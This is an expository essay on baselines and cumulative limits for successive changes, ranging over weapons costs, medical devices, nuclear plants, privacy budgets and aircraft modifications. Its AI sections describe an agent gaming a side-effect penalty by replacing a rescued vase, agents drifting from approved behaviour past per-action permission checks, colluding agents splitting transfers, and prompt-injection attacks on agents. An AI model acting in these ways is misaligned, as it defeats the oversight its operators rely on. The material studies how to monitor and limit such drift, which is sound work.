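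The lack of a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable steps is not enough to support the argument either. Drivers turn on their headlights when it gets dark, even though there is no exact moment when day becomes night. People can also choose a somewhat arbitrary stopping point and keep to it, as the Reagan administration did with its 55 advisers in El Salvador.

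## Judging a change against the present state or the original approval

A manager who approves any increase of up to 5 percent of the current running cost can let that cost double over a series of changes without breaking her rule. If she measured from the original cost instead, she would refuse a second 5 percent increase, however good the reason for it. A rule for approving successive changes has to use one of these baselines or combine them.

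Comparing a change with the original approval exposes accumulated change that a comparison with the present state hides. But it also penalizes changes that people made for good reasons, and it becomes less informative as those changes accumulate. The charity that switched from wells to rainwater tanks would gain little by comparing the site of its 300th tank with a plan for sixty wells. Lawmakers and regulators in defense, medicine and nuclear power have chosen between the two baselines in different ways.

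### Two thresholds for weapons costs

The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major weapons program's cost per unit, calculated both with and without development costs, rises too far. According to the Department of Defense, the reporting threshold used to be 15 percent above the current baseline, and programs avoided it by resetting that baseline shortly before they reached the threshold. Congress therefore added thresholds measured against the original baseline in the fiscal 2006 defense authorization act. The U.S. Code also sets higher thresholds for a "critical" breach, after which the secretary of defense must end the program or certify that it should continue.

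| Breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% |
| Critical | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a missile starts at $10 million, and its managers rebaseline every time the cost has risen 14 percent. The program never has a breach against its current baseline, but the missile costs $13.0 million after two rounds, $14.8 million after three and $16.9 million after four. Against the original baseline, the third round is a significant breach and the fourth is a critical one.

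When the new rule began, Congress rebaselined any program already more than 50 percent over its original estimate, letting its current estimate count as the original. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported afterward that the F-22A fighter and the Global Hawk drone were both that far over, and that neither overrun counted as a breach. However, the U.S. Code required later cost reports on such programs to show both the unrevised first estimate and its replacement. Growth over the first estimate could no longer trigger a review, but readers of the reports could still see it.

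A program can breach its unit-cost limit without overspending. *Grey Wolf helicopter cuts lead to cost overrun breach* (Losey, 2024) reported the Air Force's second critical breach of that year, which followed cuts to a helicopter program. Suppose a helicopter costs $1 billion to develop and $20 million to build. An order of 80 then costs $32.5 million per helicopter, and an order of 40 costs $45 million. The unit cost has risen 38 percent, enough for a critical breach, while total spending has fallen from $2.6 billion to $1.8 billion. Congress may well want to know that it is getting half as many helicopters, but the unit cost rose because of a decision to buy fewer.

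The year's first critical breach, on the Sentinel nuclear missile, was a true overrun. In July 2024 the Pentagon put the program's cost at about $141 billion, 81 percent more than it had estimated in 2020. It certified that Sentinel should continue but withdrew an earlier development approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure the program. The law lets the Pentagon revise even an original baseline after a critical breach, so the original is not permanent, though it is harder to replace than the current baseline. Sentinel still had software delays in early 2026, according to *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026).

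The watchdog group POGO has asked the 2025–2026 Congress to speed up the response to breaches and to include operating and support costs in the baseline. Including those costs would broaden the baseline but would not change when the Pentagon may replace it.

### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

Many medical devices reach the American market without direct proof that they are safe and effective. Under the 510(k) process, the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, known as the predicate. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with an even earlier device.

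In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced one such chain back from DePuy's ASR hip. The company had recalled the implant, according to The Gray Sheet's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips*. The implant's ancestry included 95 different devices, partly because a manufacturer can claim equivalence to parts of several earlier devices, which makes the ancestry branch. Two parts of a new device could each resemble something with a good record even if nobody had tested them together.

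Returning to the original baseline would not have solved this problem. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* points out that nobody assessed many of the earlier devices for safety and effectiveness, and that some are no longer in use because they worked poorly. A weapons program at least starts with an estimate that someone examined. If nobody examined the first device in a chain, comparing a new device with the first is no safer than comparing it with the latest, so regulators needed evidence from patients.

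In January 2013, the month the study appeared, the FDA proposed requiring premarket approval, its most stringent process, for all metal-on-metal total hip implants. The requirement took effect in May 2016, according to the FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. Rita Redberg, the study's senior author, warned that even this process does not always involve randomized clinical trials (UCSF, 2013).

The FDA uses a firmer baseline when a manufacturer modifies its own device. In guidance from 2017, it tells manufacturers to compare the modified device with the most recently cleared version and to consider the combined effect of every change since then. The baseline moves only after the FDA has reviewed the device again. A device can still drift over a long series of clearances, but someone outside the company has reviewed each new baseline.

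This arrangement is awkward for AI devices, because manufacturers expect to keep retraining the software. In 2022 Congress allowed them to submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without a new submission. FDA guidance also calls for an assessment of their cumulative effect, so reviewers can consider where the changes are likely to lead before any are made. Congress also blocked one route to longer chains by allowing only the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes made under the plan, to serve as a predicate.

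### "More than a minimal increase" at nuclear plants

Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, lets a US nuclear plant's operator make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a license amendment. The operator needs approval if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of a known type of accident, the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, or the severity of the consequences of either. Other criteria cover, for example, the possibility of a new type of accident.

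Before 1999, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences "may be increased" at all. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) said that a strict reading of this wording had burdened the industry without a clear safety benefit.

The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report "as updated", including revisions due because of changes since the last update. A change an operator made last month without approval can therefore become part of the baseline for this month's change. The NRC wanted engineers to work from complete and accurate information. Someone adding a pump needs to know what load the electrical system carries today, and a description from 1975 could be dangerously wrong.

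The NRC defined an increase in radiation dose as "minimal" if it uses no more than 10 percent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and if the new dose stays within a guideline for that type of accident. For a fuel-handling accident, the limit is a thyroid dose of 300 rem and the guideline is 75 rem.

In one of the NRC's examples, a change would raise the dose from 25 to 65 rem. Ten percent of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit is 27.5 rem, so the operator needs approval for the 40-rem increase. In another example, the dose rises from 50 to 70 rem. The 20-rem increase is within the permitted 25 rem, so the operator can go ahead without approval. But an operator that starts at 25 rem could make a change that brings the dose to 50, and later make an unrelated one that brings it to 70. Neither change requires approval, even though a single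 change from 25 to 65 rem would.

Judging changes against the current baseline can also penalize improvement, as some commenters on the draft rule noticed. Suppose an operator cuts the calculated dose from 60 to 25 rem, then wants to make a change that would raise it to 55. The operator needs approval for this 30-rem increase, even though the dose would still be below the original 60.

Before the rule was final, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported it in *Proposed Final Rule* (1999) but asked the NRC to explain how it would keep frequent use of the 10 percent allowance from eroding safety margins. One member, Graham Wallis, wrote that a series of such cuts would eventually reduce a margin to practically nothing. If each cut removes 10 percent of the remaining margin, seven cuts leave about 48 percent of the original (0.9^7), and 22 leave less than a tenth. Wallis added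 that the margins existed because predictions were uncertain, and that nobody had shown the uncertainty had shrunk.

Some committee members thought the dose guidelines gave enough protection because they also cap the total. That is a fair answer for doses, but not for equipment malfunctions, for which Wallis found no comparable measure of "minimal". Operators must send the NRC a summary of their changes at least every two years and keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends. An inspector could therefore reconstruct the total change, but the rule does not require anyone to compare the changed plant with the original before approving the next change.

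In mid-2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described it as possibly the most consequential in a generation. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, operators could use computer models of a plant's overall risk to show that an increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions was minimal. These models estimate, for instance, how often the reactor core would be damaged. The estimates would make it easier to add up the effects of many changes, provided someone compares the latest one with one from years earlier.

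### Baselines for AI side effects

AI researchers faced a version of this choice when they tried to train agents to finish a task without causing needless damage. One method reduces an agent's reward the further its actions move the world from a baseline. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested several baselines in simple grid worlds in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018).

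The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. A penalty for departing from this baseline doesn't distinguish the agent's effects from everyone else's. In one test, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who is about to eat it. Eating the sushi would change the world, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take it off the belt.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. With this baseline, the agent can leave the diner alone, but it has a new bad incentive. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a side effect and is penalized. The agent can avoid the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

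The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But the agent also has less reason to prevent harm from its earlier actions. Suppose a robot leaves a front door open, and the wind is about to knock over a vase in the hall. In the baseline for the robot's next step, the door is already open and the vase will break, so the robot gets no further penalty for walking away. If the penalty covers effects far enough in the future, the robot can be penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, but it still gains nothing by closing it.

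The stepwise baseline resembles the way the migration managers judged each request, except that the managers kept no running total of the effects. The agent's penalties add up over the whole task, so a hundred small effects bring a larger total penalty than one.

In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tried rewarding agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable. They still needed a baseline, because without one the agent had a reason to stop other people from using things up. The same year, Alexander Turner and colleagues used a related penalty with a stepwise baseline in a larger simulated world. Both projects trained agents in simulations, whereas companies mostly restrain today's language-model agents with permission rules and monitors. The practical question now is whether these can detect departures from what someone originally approved.

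### What rules about single actions can miss

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues that permission rules alone cannot determine whether an agent's behavior is still within its original approval. The paper models that approval as a set of acceptable action sequences, A₀. Whether a sequence belongs to A₀ depends on the whole sequence, including features such as how often the agent uses risky tools. The rules check each action separately and produce a signal, *g*, which is 1 if any action is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The paper's theorem is that no function of *g* can determine whether a sequence belongs to A₀.

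The proof uses two sequences that contain no forbidden action, one inside the approval and one outside it. Both produce *g* = 0, so anyone who sees only that value must give the same verdict on both sequences and will be wrong about one.

The theorem's formal statement requires only that A₀ include some sequences and exclude others. The proof needs a slightly stronger assumption, that the approval limits something about the sequence as a whole, beyond forbidding individual actions. If the approval allowed every sequence without a forbidden action, the signal would identify A₀ perfectly. The stronger assumption reasonably describes many real approvals, including the migration plan, but it makes the result less surprising.

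The theorem also covers only checks that ignore history. Fernandez writes that every practical mechanism known to the author does this, but a spending cap depends on what the agent has already spent, and Claude Code's auto mode counts the actions it has blocked. The theorem doesn't rule out a check that keeps a running total or, as in Fernandez's proposed remedy, a copy of the original approval.

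The paper's main simulation has six tools and runs for 300 steps. Safe tools made up 72 percent of the agent's choices in the first 50 steps and 26 percent in the last 50. The agent broke no rules and could not have, because the two forbidden tools were not among the six available and it never came near the limit on passing work to other agents. The simulation illustrates the theorem but does not test how well real rules perform.

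Fernandez then compared two drift detectors. One froze a record of the first 50 steps and used the score

D = 0.40 × change in the mix of tools + 0.35 × average risk of the tools + 0.25 × change in how far the agent delegates work

The other compared recent tool use with the agent's own history, a baseline that kept growing to include the drift. Its score peaked at 0.388 at step 261. Because the baseline had absorbed some of the drift, the score fell to 0.270 by the end, even though the agent was still moving away from its original behavior.

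The frozen detector was less impressive than this contrast suggests. Its final score was 0.217, below the other detector's, though the two are hard to compare because they measure different things. It crossed its alarm threshold of 0.20 at step 256, when most of the shift was over. More than half of its final score came from the average risk of the tools, which the formula doesn't compare with the original. In a second scenario, the agent delegated work through longer and longer chains, and the frozen detector did much better. But the other detector counted only tools, so it would have missed the longer chains whatever baseline it used.

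Fernandez created all these tests and deliberately wrote the drift into them. One used a real framework for building agents, but a mock model chose the tools, so no language model drifted. The frozen record could also raise false alarms in ordinary work. For example, a data migration starts with mostly reading and moves on to writing, and a detector that had recorded only the first day would flag this planned change as drift.

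### When to use each baseline

The current baseline suits technical questions about the next step, such as whether a new pump will overload the wiring or whether an agent has suddenly started behaving oddly. It is also enough on its own when people can easily undo a change and will check its results.

The original baseline is better for deciding whether anyone has authorized the total change. It matters most when changes are hard to reverse or when the person requesting them benefits from approval. The baseline should describe what people approved, including any planned phases, because comparing against a snapshot of early behavior will make planned progress look like drift. It is of little use if nobody examined the starting point, as with some of the devices that later clearances relied on.

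For long projects with real consequences, it is usually better to judge changes against both the present state and the original approval. The Nunn-McCurdy thresholds are a reasonable model because they allow twice as much growth over the original baseline as over the current one. This leaves room for justified change while preventing frequent rebaselining from hiding the total. When new knowledge makes the original plan obsolete, those with authority over the whole project should approve a new one and keep the old one visible beside it. The charity's trustees could have approved a plan for tanks once the fluoride results came in, and then judged the 300th tank against that plan.

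In the data migration, request 38 could have included both comparisons. The agent wanted to delete some records it had already copied, but the one-page plan had allowed it only to read them.

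## Cumulative limits on deviation, risk and resources

Comparing a project with its original approval shows how far it has moved, but someone still has to decide how much change is acceptable. A cumulative budget sets that limit in advance for a whole series of changes. It needs a unit, a rule for adding up changes, a maximum total, and a rule for what happens when that maximum is reached.

In the data migration, the operations manager could have let the agent merge up to 200 near-matching customer records on its own judgment. The unit would have been one merged record, and the rule for adding would have been a simple count. At 200, the agent would have had to stop until someone checked a sample, long before it had merged several thousand.

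Risk and privacy loss are harder to count than records. People who set limits on them have had to work out how small amounts combine, which is not always by simple addition.

### Privacy loss

A hospital that publishes statistics about its patients gives away a little information with each answer, even if it never releases a name. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to the answers. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, define the privacy loss of an answer *a* by comparing two databases that differ in one person's record:

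privacy loss = ln(probability of *a* from the first database / probability of *a* from the second)

A query is ε-differentially private if its privacy loss always stays between −ε and ε. At ε = 0.1, changing one patient's record can make any given answer at most e^0.1 (about 1.105) times as likely.

Under basic composition, the costs simply add. A hundred queries at 0.1 each cost 10, which allows some set of answers to be about 22,000 times as likely with one version of a patient's record as with another. That is hardly any protection. Advanced composition gives a different bound for *k* queries at the same ε:

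total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

Here δ is a small probability that the loss exceeds the bound. With 100 queries at 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the two terms are 1.05 and 4.80, for a total of about 5.9. The corresponding factor is about 350 instead of 22,000.

Over many queries, the advanced bound is lower because some answers point slightly toward one version of the record and others slightly toward the other, so their losses partly cancel. Basic composition assumes that every query causes its maximum loss in the same direction. With only a few queries there is little cancellation, and for the values used here the advanced bound is lower only from the 29th query onward.

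The standard composition theorems let an analyst choose each question after seeing the earlier answers, but they require the number of questions and the privacy loss allowed for each to be fixed at the start. Analysts often decide these as they go, so Rogers and colleagues introduced the privacy filter, which checks the losses allowed so far against a fixed total and cuts off access before the total is exceeded. The guarantee holds even if the analyst uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next and how much privacy loss to allow for it.

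A running sum works as a filter, and *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) uses it as the simplest example. Putting the privacy losses so far into the advanced formula does not necessarily give a valid filter. Rogers and colleagues built a valid one whose bound grows at the same rate as the advanced bound but with larger constants, and *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) later matched the constants. *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) describes a method based on Rényi differential privacy, a related measure of privacy loss, as the state of the art.

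This matters for cumulative drift because the migration agent also chose each request based on what had happened before, so a limit on its total has to hold whatever it requests next.

### Error spending in clinical trials

Suppose researchers are testing a drug that does nothing. A single test at the 5 percent level wrongly finds an effect 5 percent of the time. If they test the accumulating data five times, at equal intervals, and stop at the first significant result, the false-positive rate rises to about 14 percent. This is lower than the 23 percent (1 − 0.95^5) that five independent tests would give, because each test reuses the data from earlier ones.

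Researchers can bring the overall rate back to 5 percent by using a stricter level of about 1.6 percent at all five looks, but they then have to fix the number of looks in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed a more flexible method in 1983, now called error spending. Before the trial, the researchers choose a schedule for how much of the 5 percent they may use by the time they have a given share of the data. At each look, they set the threshold so that the chance of a first false positive at that look equals the newly available amount.

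With an even schedule, each of the five looks gets one percentage point, so the first test uses a level of 1 percent. The second can use about 1.3 percent and still add only one percentage point, because some of the trials that would give a false positive at the second look have already stopped at the first. Many real trials allot very little to the early looks, which makes it hard for a trial to stop early because of a few lucky patients and leaves the final test close to the usual 5 percent level.

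Researchers using this method can add or move a look at the data, but not because the results so far are promising, since the guarantee holds only if the timing doesn't depend on the results. A privacy filter is more flexible in this respect. Once researchers have used the full 5 percent, they cannot test again at any level without breaking the guarantee, even if the last result was very close to significance.

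### Core damage at nuclear plants

*RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a regulatory guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains how nuclear plant operators can use risk estimates to support requests for changes that need the NRC's approval. Its main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year of reactor operation. The guide's limits are easier to read per million reactor-years.

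| Increase in core damage frequency, per million reactor-years | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Considers it without requiring the plant's total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 100 |
| 1 to 10 | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times lower, covers accidents that release large amounts of radioactive material before people nearby can be protected. The NRC treats all these numbers as approximate.

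Suppose a plant starts at 30 and its operator makes twenty changes that each add 0.9. The total rises by 18, to 48, although each change falls in the most lenient category. The NRC would not normally consider a single change that added 18. The guide sets no separate limit on the sum of the increases, so the closest thing to a cumulative limit is the figure of 100 for the plant's total. The operator need not calculate that total for the smallest changes.

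Under the guide, the operator's risk model should ideally already include the effects of past changes. If it doesn't, the operator should report the calculated effect of each change that it has submitted for approval but not yet added to the model. When a request comes close to the limits, the operator should also discuss the cumulative effect of earlier changes and the trend. Reviewers then have the information they need to object, but the guide doesn't specify when they must do so.

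The guide allows operators to combine several changes in one request and to offset increases in risk with improvements. But operators should not accept a higher risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in exchange for a lower risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

### Five changes to a public contract

The EU (2014) used limits of both kinds in Article 72 of Directive 2014/24, which governs when a public authority can change a contract without holding a new competition. An authority can raise the price by up to 50 percent of the original value for necessary extra work if switching contractors is impractical and would cause significant inconvenience or duplicated costs. It can do the same when circumstances change in ways a diligent authority could not have foreseen. The 50 percent limit applies to each change separately.

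Article 72 also allows small changes without a special reason. Their net total must stay below 15 percent of the original contract value for construction works, or 10 percent for services and supplies. It must also stay below a fixed threshold, which is roughly €5 million for works. The table applies both rules to five changes to a €10 million construction contract.

| Rule | Limit on one change | Limit on all five | Highest final price |
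|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary extra work or unforeseen circumstances | €5 million | €25 million | €35 million |
| Small changes | Whatever remains of the total | Just under €1.5 million | Just under €11.5 million |

The looser rule is reasonable in that a second flood at a building site may be as hard to foresee as the first, and the authority still has to pay for repairs. The directive also forbids authorities from using successive changes to get around its rules, and they must publish a notice of each such change. But enforcing that ban requires showing what the authority intended, whereas anyone can check a cumulative limit from the contract and its amendments.

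Even the cumulative limit can miss a lot of change because it counts net value. An authority could remove €3 million of planned work, add €4 million of different work, and use only €1 million of its allowance. The directive forbids small changes that alter the overall nature of the contract, but deciding whether a change does so also takes judgment.

### Budgets for AI agents

The simplest budgets limit how often an agent can use a permission. In *AGATE* (2026), an operator can approve a tool in advance with an expiry date and limits on the amount per call, the cumulative amount and the number of uses. The migration managers could have allowed the agent to delete up to 500 records at a time and 2,000 in all, until Friday. The ledger counts permitted requests, which may differ from what the agent completed.

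*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes a budget for the losses that remain after refunds, repairs and other recovery. In its main simulation, fifty agents buy supplies for the same company, and each can spend up to $50,000 per order. The company can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. When a price alert prompts all the agents to try to buy at once, each order is within the $50,000 limit, but together they far exceed the company's daily limit.

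The proposed system counts 52 percent of each order's value, a cautious estimate of what the company could fail to recover, toward a $250,000 limit. It refuses any order that would take the total above that limit. Software outside the agents sets the amount counted for each order, so an agent can't understate the possible loss.

With only the individual limits, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average, while with the shared budget it never exceeded it. The gap grew with the number of agents, and a thousand agents with individual limits reached 48 times the tolerance. The shared budget also limited a form of salami-slicing, in which colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders. The individual limits let the whole transfer through, but the shared budget let through only $459,000, however finely the agents split it. An alternative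 that halted all buying once losses reached the limit worked worse when losses were reported late, because by then they could not be undone.

This protection also held up purchases. The budget let through all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14 percent of those in the rush that followed, and later orders had to wait until it refilled. Mohammadi also built the simulation so that charges were usually right, which is the hardest part to achieve in practice. When the system charged half the correct amount, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32 percent of runs. Charging too much only blocked useful orders, so overcharging is the safer error.

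In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a shared risk budget with real language models. Before each step, their system samples several possible results, scores the danger of each, and combines the scores into a risk estimate that gives the most weight to the worst results. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and has the agent try something else. After repeated failures, it gives a safe response and stops the task.

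On a benchmark of attacks against agents, the system reduced the average success rate of malicious instructions in the user's prompt from 77 to 45 percent across four models. For instructions hidden in material the agent reads, the rate fell from 49 to 30 percent. Performance without attacks hardly changed. These gains are useful, but many attacks still succeeded.

When Pan and colleagues removed the budget, attacks on GPT-5.2 through the user's prompt succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the full system. This shows that the budget matters, but because they did not replace it with a separate limit on each step, it does not show how much of the benefit comes from sharing the budget across steps. The attacks also do not test slow accumulation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed research up to April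 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions.

### Harms that do not add up

The most serious objection to cumulative budgets is that harms interact. Suppose a plant has two backup generators that fail independently, each with a 1 percent chance of failing when needed. Both fail together one time in 10,000. A change that raises one generator's failure rate to 10 percent increases this to 10 in 10,000, an addition of 9. Adding 9 for each generator gives a total of 19 in 10,000 after both are changed, but the true figure is 100. This is why the NRC wants the risk model to include past changes before the operator calculates the effect of the next one.

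Shared causes produce similar errors. In Mohammadi's simulation, when the price alert also cut the recoverable share of each purchase from 75 to 25 percent, the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in 59 percent of runs while the ledger still showed the company within budget. Raising the charges helped only if the system detected the change almost immediately.

Some harms cannot be seen in individual steps. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when someone is free but not why. The pattern of times it offers could reveal the reason, although no single message does. If each message adds nothing to the running total, a cumulative limit will never be reached. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls a violation cumulative when a reviewer can recognize it only by relating an action to earlier ones. Catching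 such violations requires a record of where information came from and where it went, as well as a running total.

Another option is to score the whole sequence. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) combines the risk scores of an agent's steps into one score without assuming that the steps are independent, and uses other runs to decide which scores are acceptable. This should suit tasks that agents repeat often, but it is less useful for a one-time migration, which may have no comparable runs.

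### Units, refills and unspent allowances

A budget also needs a common unit, and many harms don't have one. Nobody can say how many days without a backup equal one unauthorized login. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets where money, data loss and legal exposure cannot be converted into one another. For the migration, the managers could have set separate limits on uncertain merges, days without backups and new logins. But a project could then use 90 percent of every allowance without reaching any limit, even if the combination is worse than slightly exceeding one limit.

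Resetting a budget can make it ineffective. In one of Mohammadi's tests, a patient attacker spread its actions over three periods, and resetting the budget each time let 72 percent of them through. A reset is a form of rebaselining. It makes sense for harms that fade, such as a temporary server overload, but permanent harms, such as deleted records, need a budget that lasts as long as the project. If someone with authority decides to allow more, Mohammadi would record it as a separate exception and leave the ordinary limit unchanged, so that the extra approval stays visible.

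People may also treat an unspent budget as something to use up. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found that US federal agencies spent almost five times as much on contracts in the last week of the budget year as in an average week. Technology projects bought at the end of the year got lower quality ratings. The Justice Department, which could carry over unused technology money, had no such drop in quality.

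Carrying over unused allowances is riskier when the budget limits harm, because a quiet year would then permit twice the damage in the next. It is better to require a good reason for every step, even when much of the budget remains. The NRC does this in its guide, which asks operators to show that a change's benefits are in proportion to the added risk. An agent's budget needs a similar condition, since an agent can stay within its limit and still waste everything it spends. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) therefore pairs its spending cap with a rule that the agent must not use up the budget without leaving a result that people can recover.

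## Configuration baselines and periodic reviews of the whole system

Enforcing a limit on accumulated change requires a reliable record of what has changed. Engineers keep that record through configuration management, a method for controlling changes to complex products such as aircraft. The record shows how a system differs from the one first approved. Engineers need a separate review of the whole system to find out whether those differences are safe together.

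### How configuration management works

The standard EIA-649 sets out the principles of the method. A typical process has five steps:

1. Engineers write an approved description of the product, including its requirements, drawings, parts list and software versions. This is the baseline.
2. Anyone who wants a change submits a request that gives the reason, the cost and the other parts it affects.
3. A change board, often with members from design, production, maintenance and safety, approves or rejects the request.
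4. Staff record the decision, the version that is now current, and which copies of the product already have the change.
5. Auditors check the result. In a functional audit, they use test results to confirm that the product does what the approved description requires. In a physical audit, they compare the product itself with its drawings and parts list.

When done well, this ensures that the records match the actual system. A mechanic can look up which of three pumps a particular aircraft has, and a test engineer can be sure that the software in the laboratory is the version in service.

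It does not guarantee that the sum of the changes is safe. The data migration could have passed both audits. All forty requests had approval, so an up-to-date description would have included the paused backup, the merged records and the new logins. An auditor would have found that the system matched that description. Someone could have used the records to find the drift, but only by comparing the system with the one-page plan.

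Change boards catch some interactions because each request lists the other parts the change would affect. But the list includes only the connections its writer already knows about. Two changes made ten years apart by different engineers may interact in a way that neither request mentions.

### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the government's independent review, found that leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. In his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he called the loss "an accident waiting to happen."

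The review's summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames design flaws that manufacturers introduced at three stages over twenty years. In about 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers, carried hot air between engines so that crews could shut one down and restart it in flight. In about 1979, British Aerospace added a cooling unit that drew hot air through the same duct, which kept the duct hot for much longer in flight. In about 1989, the company permanently fitted equipment for air-to-air refueling, which created a new way for fuel to overflow.

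The danger came from the combination of a hot duct, long periods of use and escaping fuel. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that new evidence pointed to an overflow as the source of the fuel, although a leak elsewhere in the fuel system was also possible. Haddon-Cave considered each modification flawed in itself, so the Nimrod is not an example of individually sound changes adding up to an unsafe aircraft. But each modification made the earlier ones more dangerous, which a review of the latest one alone could easily have missed.

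The Ministry of Defence did commission a review of the whole Nimrod aircraft. It took the form of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, based on a search for everything that could cause a disaster. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) describes how BAE Systems and a ministry team drew it up, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave calling it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. BAE Systems handed over its part with about 40 percent of the hazards still open and 30 percent unclassified.

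Haddon-Cave thought that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This resembles Mulloy's argument from 24 safe shuttle flights, but it also mistakenly counts the first twenty years, when the aircraft did not yet have all three modifications. The version in service therefore had a much shorter record. The air force also used the aircraft much more heavily in its later years, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

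In November 2004, while the safety case team was still working, the hot-air duct for the cooling unit ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call." Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* concludes that a suitable assessment would have identified the risks introduced by the modifications. That judgment benefits from hindsight, but the safety case was meant to find such risks, and the team had four years to do it. The ministry later accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases.

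### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 received its type certificate, the government's approval of a design, in 1967. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of that design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in March 2017 by amending the 1967 certificate. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA's Changed Product Rule requires a manufacturer to show that the parts it changes, and the parts those changes affect, meet current safety standards, with some exceptions. The manufacturer need not reassess the rest. When the agency tightened the rule in 2000, the US Department of Transportation explained that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and more designs that made multiple changes to approved ones.

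Both crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically moves the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing originally designed it for high-speed conditions that airline pilots rarely encounter, and limited the movement to 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority's staff, reports that two program leaders approved a redesign on March 30, 2016. The new version also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees. About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An FAA official who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee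 could not determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had based its safety analysis on Revision C of the software requirements, which had only high-speed values for MCAS. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing did not update the analysis because it considered high speed the critical case. This was partly a failure of ordinary configuration management, since anyone comparing the revision letters could have seen that the analysis was out of date, even without understanding the software.

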